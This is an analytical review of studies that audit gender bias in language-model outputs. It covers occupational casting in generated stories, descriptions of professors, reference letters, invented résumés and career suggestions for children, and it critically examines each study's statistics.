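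Earlier chatbot text apparently matched the gender balance of the workforce more closely. In *Adding guardrails to advanced chatbots* (2023), 48% of short stories about people in management, business and finance had female pronouns, and women held 44.8% of those jobs in the United States. Women were 10% of construction managers in the stories and 8.5% in the workforce. The story percentages for single jobs are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten texts per job, so the close match may be partly luck.

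### 8,000 inspiring stories

Four models from 2024 showed the same split between professional and manual jobs. Mirza, Kulkarni and Jadhav (2024), in *Evaluating Gender, Racial, and Age Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B for 100 stories about each of 20 professions. In the US workforce figures they used, men are 80% of software engineers, but they were 1% in Gemini's stories and 0% in Claude's. Men are 69% of chief executives in the workforce, but were 6% in Gemini's stories and 0% in Claude's. They are 61% of lawyers in the workforce, but were 1% in Gemini's stories.

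Claude made the opposite error with butchers and farmers, making all of them men although more than a quarter of the real ones are women. Receptionists, nurses and interior designers were nearly always women. Computer programmers had remained male in Spillner's GPT-3.5 stories, so the result for software engineers may reflect a change between model generations, though the job titles and prompts also differ.

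Mirza and colleagues put the average gap between the four models' stories and workforce data at 37%. They don't give a formula for this number. It combines gaps in both directions, so too many female lawyers and too few female butchers both raise it. The models that classified the stories had to answer 1 for female or 0 for male. The prompt also asked for "an inspiring story". A woman who rises to the top of a male-dominated profession is a familiar inspiring plot, so the word "inspiring" may explain part of the surplus of women.

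### More women in the same order

Chen and colleagues ran the broadest of these story audits in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. They asked ten models for "a story opening and setting, including the full name of the main character", gave the character's occupation, and repeated this 75 times for each of 106 occupations, which produced 7,950 stories per model. A program inferred each character's gender from the name and agreed with hand labels in 98.77% of a sample of 3,000. Seven of the ten models were Google's, so the selection of models is less varied than its size suggests.

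Women were the main characters in roughly 65% to just over 80% of the stories, depending on the model. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only 5. The 35 are presumably the occupations where all ten models reached 80% women. In every model, the median occupation had fewer than 20% men, so each model on its own must have passed 80% women in about half of the 106 occupations.

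Chen and colleagues then set aside the level and compared the order of the jobs, from most female to most male. Invented shares for five jobs show how the two can come apart:

| Job | Women in the workforce (invented) | Women in the stories (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90% | 100% |
| Teacher | 75% | 95% |
| Lawyer | 40% | 85% |
| Engineer | 15% | 60% |
| Carpenter | 5% | 10% |
| **Average** | **45%** | **70%** |

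The stories have far too many women by the standard of this workforce, yet the jobs stand in exactly the same order. Kendall's tau measures such agreement by looking at every pair of jobs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five jobs make ten pairs. All ten agree here, so τ is 1. If 97% of the fictional lawyers were women, lawyers would overtake teachers, so one pair would disagree and τ would fall to (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Adding women to every job leaves τ unchanged as long as no job overtakes another.

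For the real stories, Chen and colleagues calculated τ once against the US workforce and once against the same 2003 ratings that Spillner used:

| Model | Women above workforce share, average in points | τ with workforce | τ with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 14 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 17 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
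| GPT-4o mini | 22 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 29 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

All ten models follow the ratings more closely than the workforce, but the difference is sometimes tiny. For GPT-4o, 78% of pairs agree with the ratings and 77% with the workforce, ignoring ties. The comparison also slightly favours the ratings, because they distinguish between more of the jobs given to the models. For example, people rated "writer" and "author" separately, but the labour statistics have one category for both.

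The order of the jobs is clearly stereotypical, but it doesn't show how large the share of women is in each job. In the invented example, engineering ranks second to last, yet the engineer is still a woman in six stories out of ten. It seems odd to call that a stereotype of engineers as men. Carpentry is different, because both its rank and its share of women fit the stereotype that the job is for men.

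### One gender per job

Averages over many jobs can also hide how little a model varies gender within each job. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium fill in profiles of people in 41 US occupations, including their gender. They collected 10,000 profiles per job from each model, except DeepSeek, from which they collected 1,000. In the typical job, DeepSeek and Mistral each gave every profile the same gender, while GPT-4 gave 99% of profiles the same gender and Gemini 89%.

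Each model usually gave people in the same job the same gender. In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, the model mostly chose the gender that is the minority in the real workforce. Women are 23% of chefs, but all four models made most chefs women (59% to 100%). Gemini also made women 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers, compared with 20% and 15% in the workforce. The models still wrote truck drivers, electricians and construction workers as men.

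Of the 27 reversals, 20 were from a male majority to a female one. There were more chances for a reversal in that direction, because the median job on the list has only about 36% women.

Van der Linden and colleagues also tried to separate a general shift towards one gender from the exaggeration of existing majorities. They fitted a curve that predicts the share of women in the profiles from their share in the workforce. At the median job, the share of women in profiles was 7 to 11 percentage points above the workforce share for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, and 8 points below it for Gemini. The paper's pooled estimate is 6 points below, which is hard to reconcile with three of the four models being above. The exaggeration is easier to trust because the fitted curve was S-shaped for all four models. As the workforce became more lopsided, profiles became almost entirely male or almost entirely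 female. This exaggeration was weakest in Gemini.

This uniformity may come partly from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method that shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested DPO as a way to make models match a target mix of women and men. DPO failed badly because it pushes a model towards a single best response. A developer who judges stories one at a time has no reason to notice that all the lawyers are women.

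### Audits without a female majority

Other audits found a much smaller surplus of women, or none. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), ChatGPT wrote 360 texts about people in nine professions and four countries, and 52% of the characters were men, although 90% of the nurses were women. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a gap of about 2% between women and men across 25 occupations. In the GPT-4 stories that Sterlie and colleagues collected, nearly all mathematicians were men, and Kazemi and colleagues found a male skew in scripts for generated media.

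The choice of jobs explains some of the disagreement. The same model will write about more women when given a list of mostly lawyers, scientists and executives than when given a list of tradespeople. This can't explain all of it, since mathematicians ought to follow the same pattern as scientists.

In Chinese, chatbots leaned towards men overall. A 2026 audit gave DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 sentences about people in 72 occupations and had them fill a gap with the Chinese word for "he" or "she". A typical sentence described a senior worker mentoring a new employee. Averaged over the 72 jobs, women's share was 46.6% in the census, 44.3% in Qwen's answers and 40.6% in DeepSeek's. Women make up 45% of physicians in the census but were 37% and 33% in the two models' answers, unlike in the English stories, where many of the doctors are women.

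The audit concluded that both models exaggerate whichever gender is in the majority. The figures for individual jobs support this better when the majority is male. Women are 25% of private business owners in the census, but only 12% in Qwen's answers and 15% in DeepSeek's. However, both models understated the female majority among nursing staff, who are 93% women in the census but 65% in Qwen's answers and 77% in DeepSeek's. DeepSeek significantly overstated women's share in only four of the 29 jobs with a female majority.

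The audit also used the 2010 census. It ran at a temperature of 0, so its 1,000 rounds per job differed mainly in the order of the questions and options, and its very narrow margins of error shouldn't inspire much confidence. Still, its results contrast sharply with the English profiles, in which a slightly later DeepSeek model put women above their workforce share at the median job. The two audits differ in language, task and baseline, and any of these could explain the contrast.

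### Did developers' corrections add the women?

Spillner suggests that the surplus of women is an overcorrection. The people who give feedback during training may have known that "the doctor is a man" is a textbook stereotype and rewarded stories that avoided it. Fewer of them would have thought about the stereotype that butchers are men. This would explain why so many of the reversed jobs are well-known examples of gender stereotypes. She offers this only as a hypothesis, and also suggests that short stories published online may favour heroines in these jobs. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right for a closed model like ChatGPT.

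To test this, Chen and colleagues ran their prompt on GPT-2 XL, a model from before this kind of training became common. Men were the main characters in 82% of its stories. The result fits the hypothesis, but GPT-2 XL is also much smaller and older than GPT-4o and learned from different text. Any of these differences could have affected the characters' gender. Van der Linden and colleagues link Gemini's female engineers to Google's documented efforts at diversity, but the document they cite is about Gemini's image generator.

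*Neutrality Bites* (2026) examined about 23,800 stories about animal heroes written by six models. GPT-5.1 made the animal male in 65.2% of its stories and female in 1.8%, so a general preference for female characters doesn't explain the increase in women in stories about jobs. The result is consistent with a correction aimed at human professions, but also with several other explanations.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They used OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released copies from each stage of training. The base model has only learned to continue text. The next copy has also trained on example answers, the third on preference pairs with DPO, and the last on tasks whose answers a program can check. Gadhia and colleagues asked each copy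 for short narratives about people in 15 occupations and compared the odds of a female character, meaning the number of women per man:

| Stage | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Preference pairs | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| Checkable tasks | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

At the final stage, a job with 50% women in the base model's stories would rise to about 76%, and one with 5% would rise to about 14%. Multiplying the odds in every job by the same number raises the average and keeps the jobs in the same order, which is the pattern Chen and colleagues found. The regression assumes a single multiplier for all jobs, so it can't prove that the order stayed the same, but in the raw shares, jobs dominated by men were still the least likely to get a female character.

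So later training was associated with more women. But the base model already gave women more than their workforce share in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered, before any feedback or example answers could have corrected it. The example answers also contained no obvious correction, since female words such as "she" and "mother" were only 7.7% more common in them than male ones, and the people they mentioned in particular jobs were mostly men.

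The size of the first increase, from 1 to 2.31, is also uncertain, because some of it may come from a difference in prompt wording. The base model can't follow instructions, so its prompt was worded differently and ended with the opening of a story. The three later copies shared a prompt, but their intervals overlap so much that the steady rise between them could be due to chance.

When the prompt said that the person had been to university, the odds that the models made the person a woman doubled, with occupation held constant. This supports Spillner's observation about status, because it suggests that the models associate women with education or prestige in general, not just with a few famous job titles.

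Gadhia and colleagues did not analyse the gender content of the preference pairs, where the kind of correction Spillner has in mind would most likely be found. They also studied only one small open model, and the feedback used to train ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could be quite different. None of these studies trained the same base model both with and without feedback that favours women in male-dominated jobs, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of a correction.

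## How professors and job candidates are described

Unlike audits of casting, audits of portrayal state the person's gender in the prompt and compare the traits, achievements and experience the model adds for each gender. Most use teaching evaluations, reference letters and résumés, because people read these documents to judge someone.

### GPT-4 evaluates Mary and John Woods

In *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Huang (2024) asked GPT-4 to write short evaluations of a university teacher from a student's perspective. The teacher was either Mary Woods, "a female", or John Woods, "a male", and taught computer science, engineering, economics, education, psychology or foreign languages. Huang ran each of the 12 prompts 30 times, producing 360 evaluations.

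A program then extracted the adjectives, and Huang ranked them by odds ratio. If a word appears m times among the M adjectives in the men's evaluations and f times among the F adjectives in the women's, then:

OR = [m / (M − m)] / [f / (F − f)]

A ratio of 1 means the word is equally common for women and men. In the engineering evaluations, "available" in the sense of approachable described women 12 times and men twice, while "admirable" described women once and men six times. Suppose, for illustration, that each set had 1,000 adjectives. The ratio for "available" is then (2/998) / (12/988), or about 0.17, and the ratio for "admirable" is (6/994) / (1/999), or about 6. Huang took logarithms of the ratios. In this example they are about −1.8 and +1.8, so the two words lean equally far in opposite directions.

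The ratio doesn't show how likely such a gap is to arise by chance. If "admirable" were equally likely for men and women, seven uses would still split six to one or more unevenly about one time in eight. Fourteen uses would split 12 to 2 or more unevenly only about one time in 77. But Huang picked out the ten most lopsided adjectives for each gender in each subject, and among all the adjectives in the evaluations, a few will look this lopsided even if the model treats both teachers alike. Huang also dropped words with a ratio below 0.1 or above 10 as possible anomalies. That rule removes every word GPT-4 used for only one gender, which could include the most stereotyped words.

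Huang sorted the remaining words by theme. Words about approachability and support, such as "supportive", "empathetic", "helpful" and "accessible", were more common on the women's lists, mostly in engineering, economics and psychology. Words about entertainment, such as "enjoyable", "intriguing" and "interesting", were more common on the men's lists. Words about excellence were about equally common on both. This fits older research showing that real students tend to see female teachers as warmer and expect more personal support from them.

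The sorting was Huang's own judgement, and many words on the lists don't fit the pattern. In computer science, the women's list has "innovative", "challenging" and "inspiring", while the men's has "slow" and "difficult". "Contagious" is on the men's list in education and the women's in psychology. Some adjectives, such as "online" and "linguistic", presumably describe the course rather than the teacher.

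Huang's second method was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, learned from the contexts in which the word occurs, so that words used in similar contexts have a high cosine similarity (cos). For an adjective w, a set A of male names and a set B of female names, the test calculates:

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

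It adds up s for the men's adjectives and subtracts the sum for the women's. A positive result means that the men's adjectives are closer to male names than the women's adjectives are. Huang repeated the test with career words in place of male names and family words in place of female ones, and also had a program score how positive the listed adjectives were:

| Subject | WEAT, male and female names | WEAT, career and family words | Positivity, women's list minus men's |
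|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1.047 | 0.187 | 0.099 |
| Engineering | 0.045 | −0.181 | 0.130 |
| Economics | 0.525 | −0.151 | 0.045 |
| Education | −0.224 | −0.407 | 0.077 |
| Psychology | 0.589 | 0.546 | 0.127 |
| Foreign languages | 0.414 | −0.452 | −0.014 |

The name scores for GPT-4 are positive in five subjects, but they don't correspond to its descriptions of women as supportive. Engineering, where it called women available, inclusive and supportive, scores almost zero. Computer science has the highest score, although its list for women is arguably the more agentic of the two. The career and family words showed no consistent pattern, which Huang treats as a null result.

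The adjectives describing women were more positive than those describing men in five of the six subjects (p = 0.038). The test is small, comparing six subject averages with six others. Warm words also tend to be positive, so a higher score is compatible with a stereotype.

### Professors in German and English

In *How Prevalent is Gender Bias in ChatGPT?*, Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, in German and English, about female professors, male professors and professors of unspecified gender. They imagined the user as someone working in a university's communications office.

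One request was for an article on why women, men or people in general should become professors. When the prompt didn't mention gender, ChatGPT wrote about intellectual freedom, the joy of teaching, influence on politics and society, and job security. When the prompt specified women or men, ChatGPT dropped all of these reasons and wrote about gender equality. In one German answer about men, it claimed there was "a noticeable shortage of male professors", although men are overrepresented in senior academic posts.

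Urchs and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback taught the model to give a stock argument about equality whenever a prompt mentions gender. They ran each of these prompts only once, so it is unknown how often the model does this, but the same reasoning appeared for both genders and in both languages. When a woman asked why she should become a professor, the answer discussed her duty to other women but not the pleasures of the job.

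They also asked what makes a good professor and requested an article about a professor who had won a prize, repeating each prompt ten times for each gender and language. When the prompt didn't specify a gender, every prizewinner was a woman in both languages. Gross's example of a bearded economics professor dates from the same summer. About half of the male prizewinners were physicists, while the women worked in a wider range of fields, all in science and technology. The articles praised everyone's research, teaching and service in similar terms and hardly differed in length.

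To look for subtler differences, Urchs and colleagues counted words from published lists of masculine-coded and feminine-coded terms. The answers contained few of these words, and those they did contain were often coded for the opposite gender to the person described. English articles about female prizewinners used 13 of the 52 masculine-coded words, more than the articles about men did, and 10 of the 50 feminine-coded words.

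In the answers about good professors, the most frequent masculine-coded word was "courage" in English and "mutig" (brave) in German, probably because the answers said that good professors encourage students. The study counted every occurrence of a word stem. If that includes stems inside longer words, "encourages" counts as "courage" and its German equivalent, "ermutigt", counts as "mutig", so saying that a professor encourages students would add to the masculine count.

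Wan and Chang used a trained classifier instead of word lists, and they did find a gap between women and men. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B write reviews of professors with various names, genders and races, and measured how far agentic sentences outnumbered communal ones. In all three models, this balance differed more between women and men than it did in student reviews from RateMyProfessors. The comparison is loose, because the students were writing about real people and the models were not. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 also described Black professors, especially Black women, in the least agentic terms of any racial group.

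### Reference letters from matched biographies

Studies have often found that human-written reference letters use more agentic language for men and more communal language for women. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, tested whether chatbot-written letters do the same. The title paraphrases two ChatGPT letters for students at the same university. One described Kelly as "a well-liked member" of the community, and the other described Joseph as "a natural leader".

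Wan and colleagues first gave ChatGPT little more than a name, gender, age and occupation, and collected 120 recommendation letters. They calculated odds ratios for whole categories of words to avoid relying on rare single words. Agentic words had a ratio of 1.18, so their odds were 18% higher in letters for men. The ratio was 1.07 for leadership words, 1.00 for professional words, 0.91 for communal words and 0.84 for words about personal life. Nearly all the ratios fit the stereotypes, but most are close to 1, and the researchers present these results as preliminary.

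The prompts in the main experiment contained Wikipedia biographies, each in a male and a female version with the same career. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca, a small open model, wrote 4,228. Classifiers labelled each sentence as formal or informal, positive or negative, and agentic or communal.

Wan and colleagues report the differences as t statistics, which grow with the number of letters and so don't show how large a difference is. Cohen's d does, because it divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual letters. If half the letters were for each gender, the figures convert as follows:

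| Share of sentences that are | ChatGPT, t | ChatGPT, d | Alpaca, t | Alpaca, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 1.48 | 0.04 | 3.04 | 0.09 |
| Positive | 5.93 | 0.15 | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| Agentic | 10.47 | 0.27 | 8.42 | 0.26 |

All six differences favour men. Wan and colleagues call them all significant, but they accept p-values up to 0.1. At the usual limit of 0.05, ChatGPT's difference in formality and Alpaca's in positivity would not be significant. The difference in agency is statistically clear but modest. With a d of 0.27, a randomly chosen man's letter would be more agentic than a randomly chosen woman's about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

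The agency classifier was also fairly weak. When Wan and Chang later tested it on their own sentences, it was right only 66% of the time. Random errors would hide part of a real difference, so the true gap could be larger. But errors that depend on gender could create a gap that isn't there, for example if the classifier had learned to associate "he" with agency.

Wan and colleagues also claim that the models amplify bias when they make things up. They used a program to find sentences in the letters that the biography didn't support. They then tested whether these sentences were less formal, positive and agentic than the full letters for women, and more so for men. Half of the tests gave extremely small p-values, which they interpret as amplification.

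The other half of the tests gave p-values of 0.99 or 1.00, which in a one-sided test indicate a strong difference in the opposite direction. ChatGPT's invented sentences were less agentic than its full letters for women, as predicted, but they were also less agentic for men. They were also more formal and more positive for both. The tests therefore mostly show how invented sentences differ from the rest of a letter. Amplification would mean a wider gap between women and men in the invented sentences than elsewhere, and these tests didn't compare the gaps.

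The letters also seem to contradict Huang's null result for career and family words. In ChatGPT's letters, the WEAT score for these words was 0.90 for nouns and 0.54 for adjectives. Huang suggests that letters discuss careers and family life more than teaching evaluations do, which may explain the difference. The choice of words may matter as much, since Wan and colleagues tested only words that already belonged to one of their stereotype categories, such as "expert" and "beauty". The full lists are more mixed, and ChatGPT's typical adjectives for men included "humble", "generous" and "kind".

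### Six prompts and 1,400 letters

*What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, 2024) is the most careful test of wording. It reports three preregistered studies, meaning that the hypotheses and analysis were recorded in advance. Research assistants typed each request into ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5 at the time, and closed the browser before the next one. The requests used the 100 most popular names for men and the 100 most popular names for women in the United States over the past century.

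The first study used three short prompts, for a research position, an early career award and a "kind colleague award". The second used longer versions of the same three. Each prompt produced one letter per name. Kaplan's team scored the letters with LIWC, a program that calculates the percentage of words in a text that match each of its dictionaries. They added dictionaries of agentic and communal words drawn from research on human letters. They also corrected for the number of tests, since 28 comparisons per prompt would likely produce some false positives.

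They expected more agentic words for men and more communal words for women on the two award prompts, and no difference for the research position. The results were much less tidy:

| Letter for | Agentic words more common for | Communal words more common for |
|---|---|---|
| A research position | no difference | no difference |
| An early career award | men | no difference |
| A kind colleague award | men | women |
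| A research position in Colorado | no difference | no difference |
| A biological scientist career achievement and innovation award | women | women |
| A hardworking and compassionate colleague award | women | women |

Communal words were never more common in descriptions of men. Agentic words were more common for men twice and for women twice, and both results for women came from the longer award prompts. Length alone can't explain those two results, because the two longest prompts also differ from the short ones in content, and the longer research prompt showed no difference. Some of LIWC's other categories differed between women and men even where agentic words did not.

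Kaplan's most consistent result concerned "clout", a LIWC score meant to capture the confident style of people with high status. Letters for women scored higher on five of the six prompts, with large effects. The paper links this to a paternalistic tone in writing about women, but pronoun use might be a simpler explanation. The clout formula counts social words, among other things, and letters for women also had more "social referents" on five prompts and more personal pronouns on four. If ChatGPT wrote "she" where it would have repeated a man's name, all three scores could rise without any change in tone.

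For the third study, the team requested the early career letter 100 times for Mary and 100 times for James. Mary's letters contained more communal words but also more agentic ones, whereas women's names as a group had received fewer agentic words than men's on the same prompt. One pair of names can evidently give the opposite result from a hundred pairs, which is a problem for Huang's comparison of Mary and John Woods. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and even the direction of a bias likewise depended on the cue that signalled the group.

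Later summaries omit these complications. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that GPT-3.5's letters had more agentic terms for men and communal language for women. The letters showed both differences for only one of the six prompts, the kind colleague award.

### Do newer models write the same letters?

Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, repeated much of this analysis with ChatGPT-5.0 in October 2025. They wrote 30 descriptions of a mentor and an applicant for training in orthopaedic surgery, and submitted each one twice, once for "Hannah" and once for "Eric". They analysed the letters with LIWC and Kaplan's agentic and communal dictionaries.

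The old stereotype of agentic men and communal women was either gone or too weak to detect. Agentic words made up 2.15% of the men's letters and 2.11% of the women's, or roughly six and a half words in a letter of about 300. Communal words made up 0.88% of the men's letters and 0.86% of the women's. Clout and length didn't differ significantly either.

Three of the other categories differed by gender. Letters for women had more auxiliary verbs such as "can" (p = 0.045), more words about communication (p = 0.047) and more personal pronouns (p = 0.005). Mao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's letters contain "nuanced and systematic" gender differences. But they tested 30 categories, besides two that count male and female words, and did not correct for the number of tests. One or two categories would be expected to reach 0.05 by chance, and none of the three would remain significant after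 the correction that Kaplan's team used.

A repeat of the experiment gives another reason for doubt. When the applicant was called "Alex" and only the pronouns differed, all three differences disappeared and a new one appeared, in "prosocial" words such as "dependable" and "loyal" (3.27% for women and 2.79% for men, p = 0.003). Mao and colleagues suggest that a gendered name and a pronoun together signal gender more strongly than a pronoun alone. That could explain why the three differences disappeared, but not why a new one appeared.

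The study is too small to show that GPT-5 has no bias in agency:

| Study | Letters | Measure of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 10,256 from biographies | Share of agentic sentences | Men higher, d about 0.27 |
| Kaplan | 1,400 from one-line prompts | Share of agentic words | Direction depends on the prompt |
| Mao and colleagues | 60 from matched descriptions | Share of agentic words | No difference found |

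With 30 pairs, Mao and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.53 or more, twice the size of the gap in the 2023 letters. Their p-value for agentic words implies a margin of error of about 0.27 percentage points, so the true difference could be nearly one word per letter in either direction. A reader would hardly notice one word, but it is harder to say whether a one-word difference in each of thousands of letters would affect admissions.

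The profession may also explain part of the improvement. According to a review that Mao and colleagues cite, human-written letters for orthopaedic training show no significant bias against women, so a model that imitated them would have little bias to copy. Testing GPT-5 on the six prompts from 2023 would separate the model's effect from the task's.

Word lists may also miss differences that nobody thought to list. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) used classifiers, a more open-ended method, on human-written letters. Even after names, pronouns and other explicit markers were removed, the classifiers identified the applicant's gender with up to 68% accuracy. This result is ambiguous because the women and men may have had different strengths or experience. With chatbot letters written from matched prompts, any accuracy above 50% would have to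 come from the model's choice of words.

### Younger women on invented résumés

Résumés let auditors compare something more concrete than adjectives. For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (*Nature*, 2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan had GPT-4o mini write résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. They prompted it to include a date of birth, a graduation date and the total years of relevant experience. They used 16 female and 16 male names and ran each combination of name and occupation 20 times, which produced 34,560 résumés. Gross's CV example has only two lists of skills.

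Guilbeault and colleagues used names matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age group they suggest. They also ran a version without names, in which the model chose the applicant's gender itself:

| Women compared with men in the same occupation | Names in the prompt | Gender chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.6 years younger | 1.3 years younger |
| Graduation | 1.3 years more recent | 1.2 years more recent |
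| Relevant experience | 0.92 years less | not given |

Compared with the candidates in résumés the model wrote with no name or gender, the women were younger and less experienced, and the men were older and more experienced. These differences have no obvious basis in the workforce, since US census data show no clear age difference between working women and men.

A gap of a year or two is small compared with the range of ages in any occupation, but it is much easier to interpret than a difference in clout or positivity. If someone asks for a draft résumé and leaves out the dates, a woman's draft will on average show almost a year less experience than a man's. This wouldn't affect applicants who supply their own dates, and American résumés don't normally include a date of birth.

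Guilbeault and colleagues then gave the résumés back to GPT-4o mini and asked it to score each one from 1 to 100 for quality and fit with the job. Older applicants scored higher. The correlation between age and score was 0.27, so age accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. Scores rose more with age for men than for women, and older men scored highest. Among young applicants, however, women scored higher than men.

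In the paper's regressions, each year of age added 0.04 points to the score when occupation and name were held constant. Being 1.6 years younger would therefore lower women's scores by less than a tenth of a point out of 100. Men gained another 0.04 points per year, which adds up to 1.6 points between the ages of 25 and 65. That could matter if an employer ranks many similar applicants by score, because the model gave most of them scores in the 90s. It would matter much less if the employer used the score only to separate strong applicants from weak ones.

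The ratings don't show how the model would score a woman and a man with the same résumé. Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* says that older men received higher ratings even when their résumés were based on the same initial information. That information was only a name and an occupation, and the model made up everything else. An older man's higher score may reflect his gender, or better qualifications that the model invented for him.

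Tests that hold the application constant give conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises several of them. In one audit of more than 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favoured names that sounded white and female. In another, with 42 prompt templates, the advice disadvantaged women and racial minorities, and Black women most of all. A preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran used applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only in the name. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Switching the model between rating and ranking applicants made about as much difference as changing the applicants' identity.

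*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had models act as recruiters and as job seekers, and changed only the language of the job adverts. Whether an advert used agentic or communal vocabulary affected how the models treated women and men. A test without the explicit gender label in the prompt indicated that the models had been responding to that label rather than to another difference between the candidates.

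## Which careers chatbots suggest to girls and boys

Many pupils now use chatbots while they are still choosing a field, a choice people have usually made by the time they write a résumé. In a survey of several countries, UNICEF Innocenti (2026) found that 15- to 17-year-olds were more likely to have used AI than 12- to 14-year-olds in all but one country. In six countries, more than half of the older group had used it. Many school systems also make pupils pick subjects or a type of school at these ages.

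### Ten suggestions for Emma, ten for Noah

Due, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models*, wrote prompts as a child might, giving ChatGPT a first name and an age and requesting "a 10 element list of what I can become when I grow up". They used the free web version, which ran GPT-3.5 at the time, and opened a new chat for every prompt. They used names to indicate gender because "I am a girl" sounded staged and might have triggered ChatGPT's moderation filter.

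The study used the ten most popular girls' names and the ten most popular boys' names, mostly from the years when the imagined children would have been born. The children were 10 or 15 in English and Danish, 12 or 16 in Catalan, and 16 in Hindi, because pupils in those school systems face a transition around these ages. The study collected eight lists for each name and age, or 1,120 in total.

Due and colleagues then counted how many suggestions in each list belonged to science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They counted scientists, engineers, developers and biologists but not doctors or nurses, and gave half a point for partly STEM suggestions. The list for Lily, aged 10, scored 2, for "Environmental Scientist" and "Engineer", and the list for Ethan, aged 15, scored 2.5. Lily and Ethan are also the names of the artist and the engineer in Gross's story, but here their lists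 hardly differ. The largest difference was between Aiden, with 7.5, and Isabella, with 1.5, both aged 15.

"Astronaut" on its own did not count as a STEM suggestion, because ChatGPT had included it in every list in a pilot study. This does not affect the gap between girls and boys aged 10 in English, since all 160 of those lists included it, but it does affect the comparison by age. Only 48 of the 160 lists for 15-year-olds included it, a drop of 0.7 per list, while technology suggestions rose by only 0.2 per list. If "astronaut" had counted, the small increase in STEM suggestions with age in English would probably have become a decrease.

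To test the difference, Due and colleagues used a two-way analysis of variance, which splits the STEM count y of each list into parts:

y = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + (αβ)ᵢⱼ + ε

Here μ is the overall average, αᵢ the effect of gender and βⱼ the effect of age. The term (αβ)ᵢⱼ allows the gender gap to change with age, and ε is the remaining random variation. Counts like these are usually lopsided, so these were first transformed to suit the test. The statistic F compares the variation between girls and boys with the random variation. It would be around 1 if gender made no difference, and a value above about 3.9 would be significant at the usual 0.05 level. For gender, F ranged from 37 in Danish to 87 in English.

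Cohen's d is again a better guide to the size of the gap. For equal groups and N lists in total, d = 2√(F/N), which gives:

| Language | Ages | Lists | Gap in favour of boys, d | STEM suggestions and age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 and 15 | 320 | 1.04 | Slightly more at 15 |
| Danish | 10 and 15 | 320 | 0.68 | More at 15 |
| Catalan | 12 and 16 | 320 | 0.90 | Fewer for girls at 16, more for boys |
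| Hindi | 16 | 160 | 1.19 | One age only |

These gaps are large. A randomly chosen boy's list would have more STEM suggestions than a randomly chosen girl's about 77% of the time in English and about 69% of the time in Danish. The gap in agency in the reference letters that ChatGPT wrote for Wan and colleagues was smaller, with a d of 0.27.

Boys got about one more STEM suggestion than girls in a list of ten jobs. Due and colleagues conclude that boys got "in most cases 10% more", but they present the counts for each language and age as box plots, without averages. The median English list had three STEM suggestions. Roughly three quarters of the girls' lists had three or fewer, and three quarters of the boys' lists had three or more. In the pilot study, which used ten lists for each child, the average was 2.4 for Anna and 3.6 for John, both aged 9. Lists in the other three languages generally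 had fewer STEM suggestions than the English ones.

The analysis treats eight lists for Emma as if they were for eight different girls, which exaggerates the amount of evidence. But even if ChatGPT had written eight identical lists for each name and age, the gap would still be significant in all four languages, though only just in Danish.

### What girls got instead of technology

In all four languages, ChatGPT suggested careers in technology and engineering more often to boys and careers in art and writing more often to girls. Girls also got more suggestions for jobs with animals or in environmental protection, although these rarely came up in Hindi. In English and Danish, ChatGPT suggested architecture more often to boys, even though it is also a creative field.

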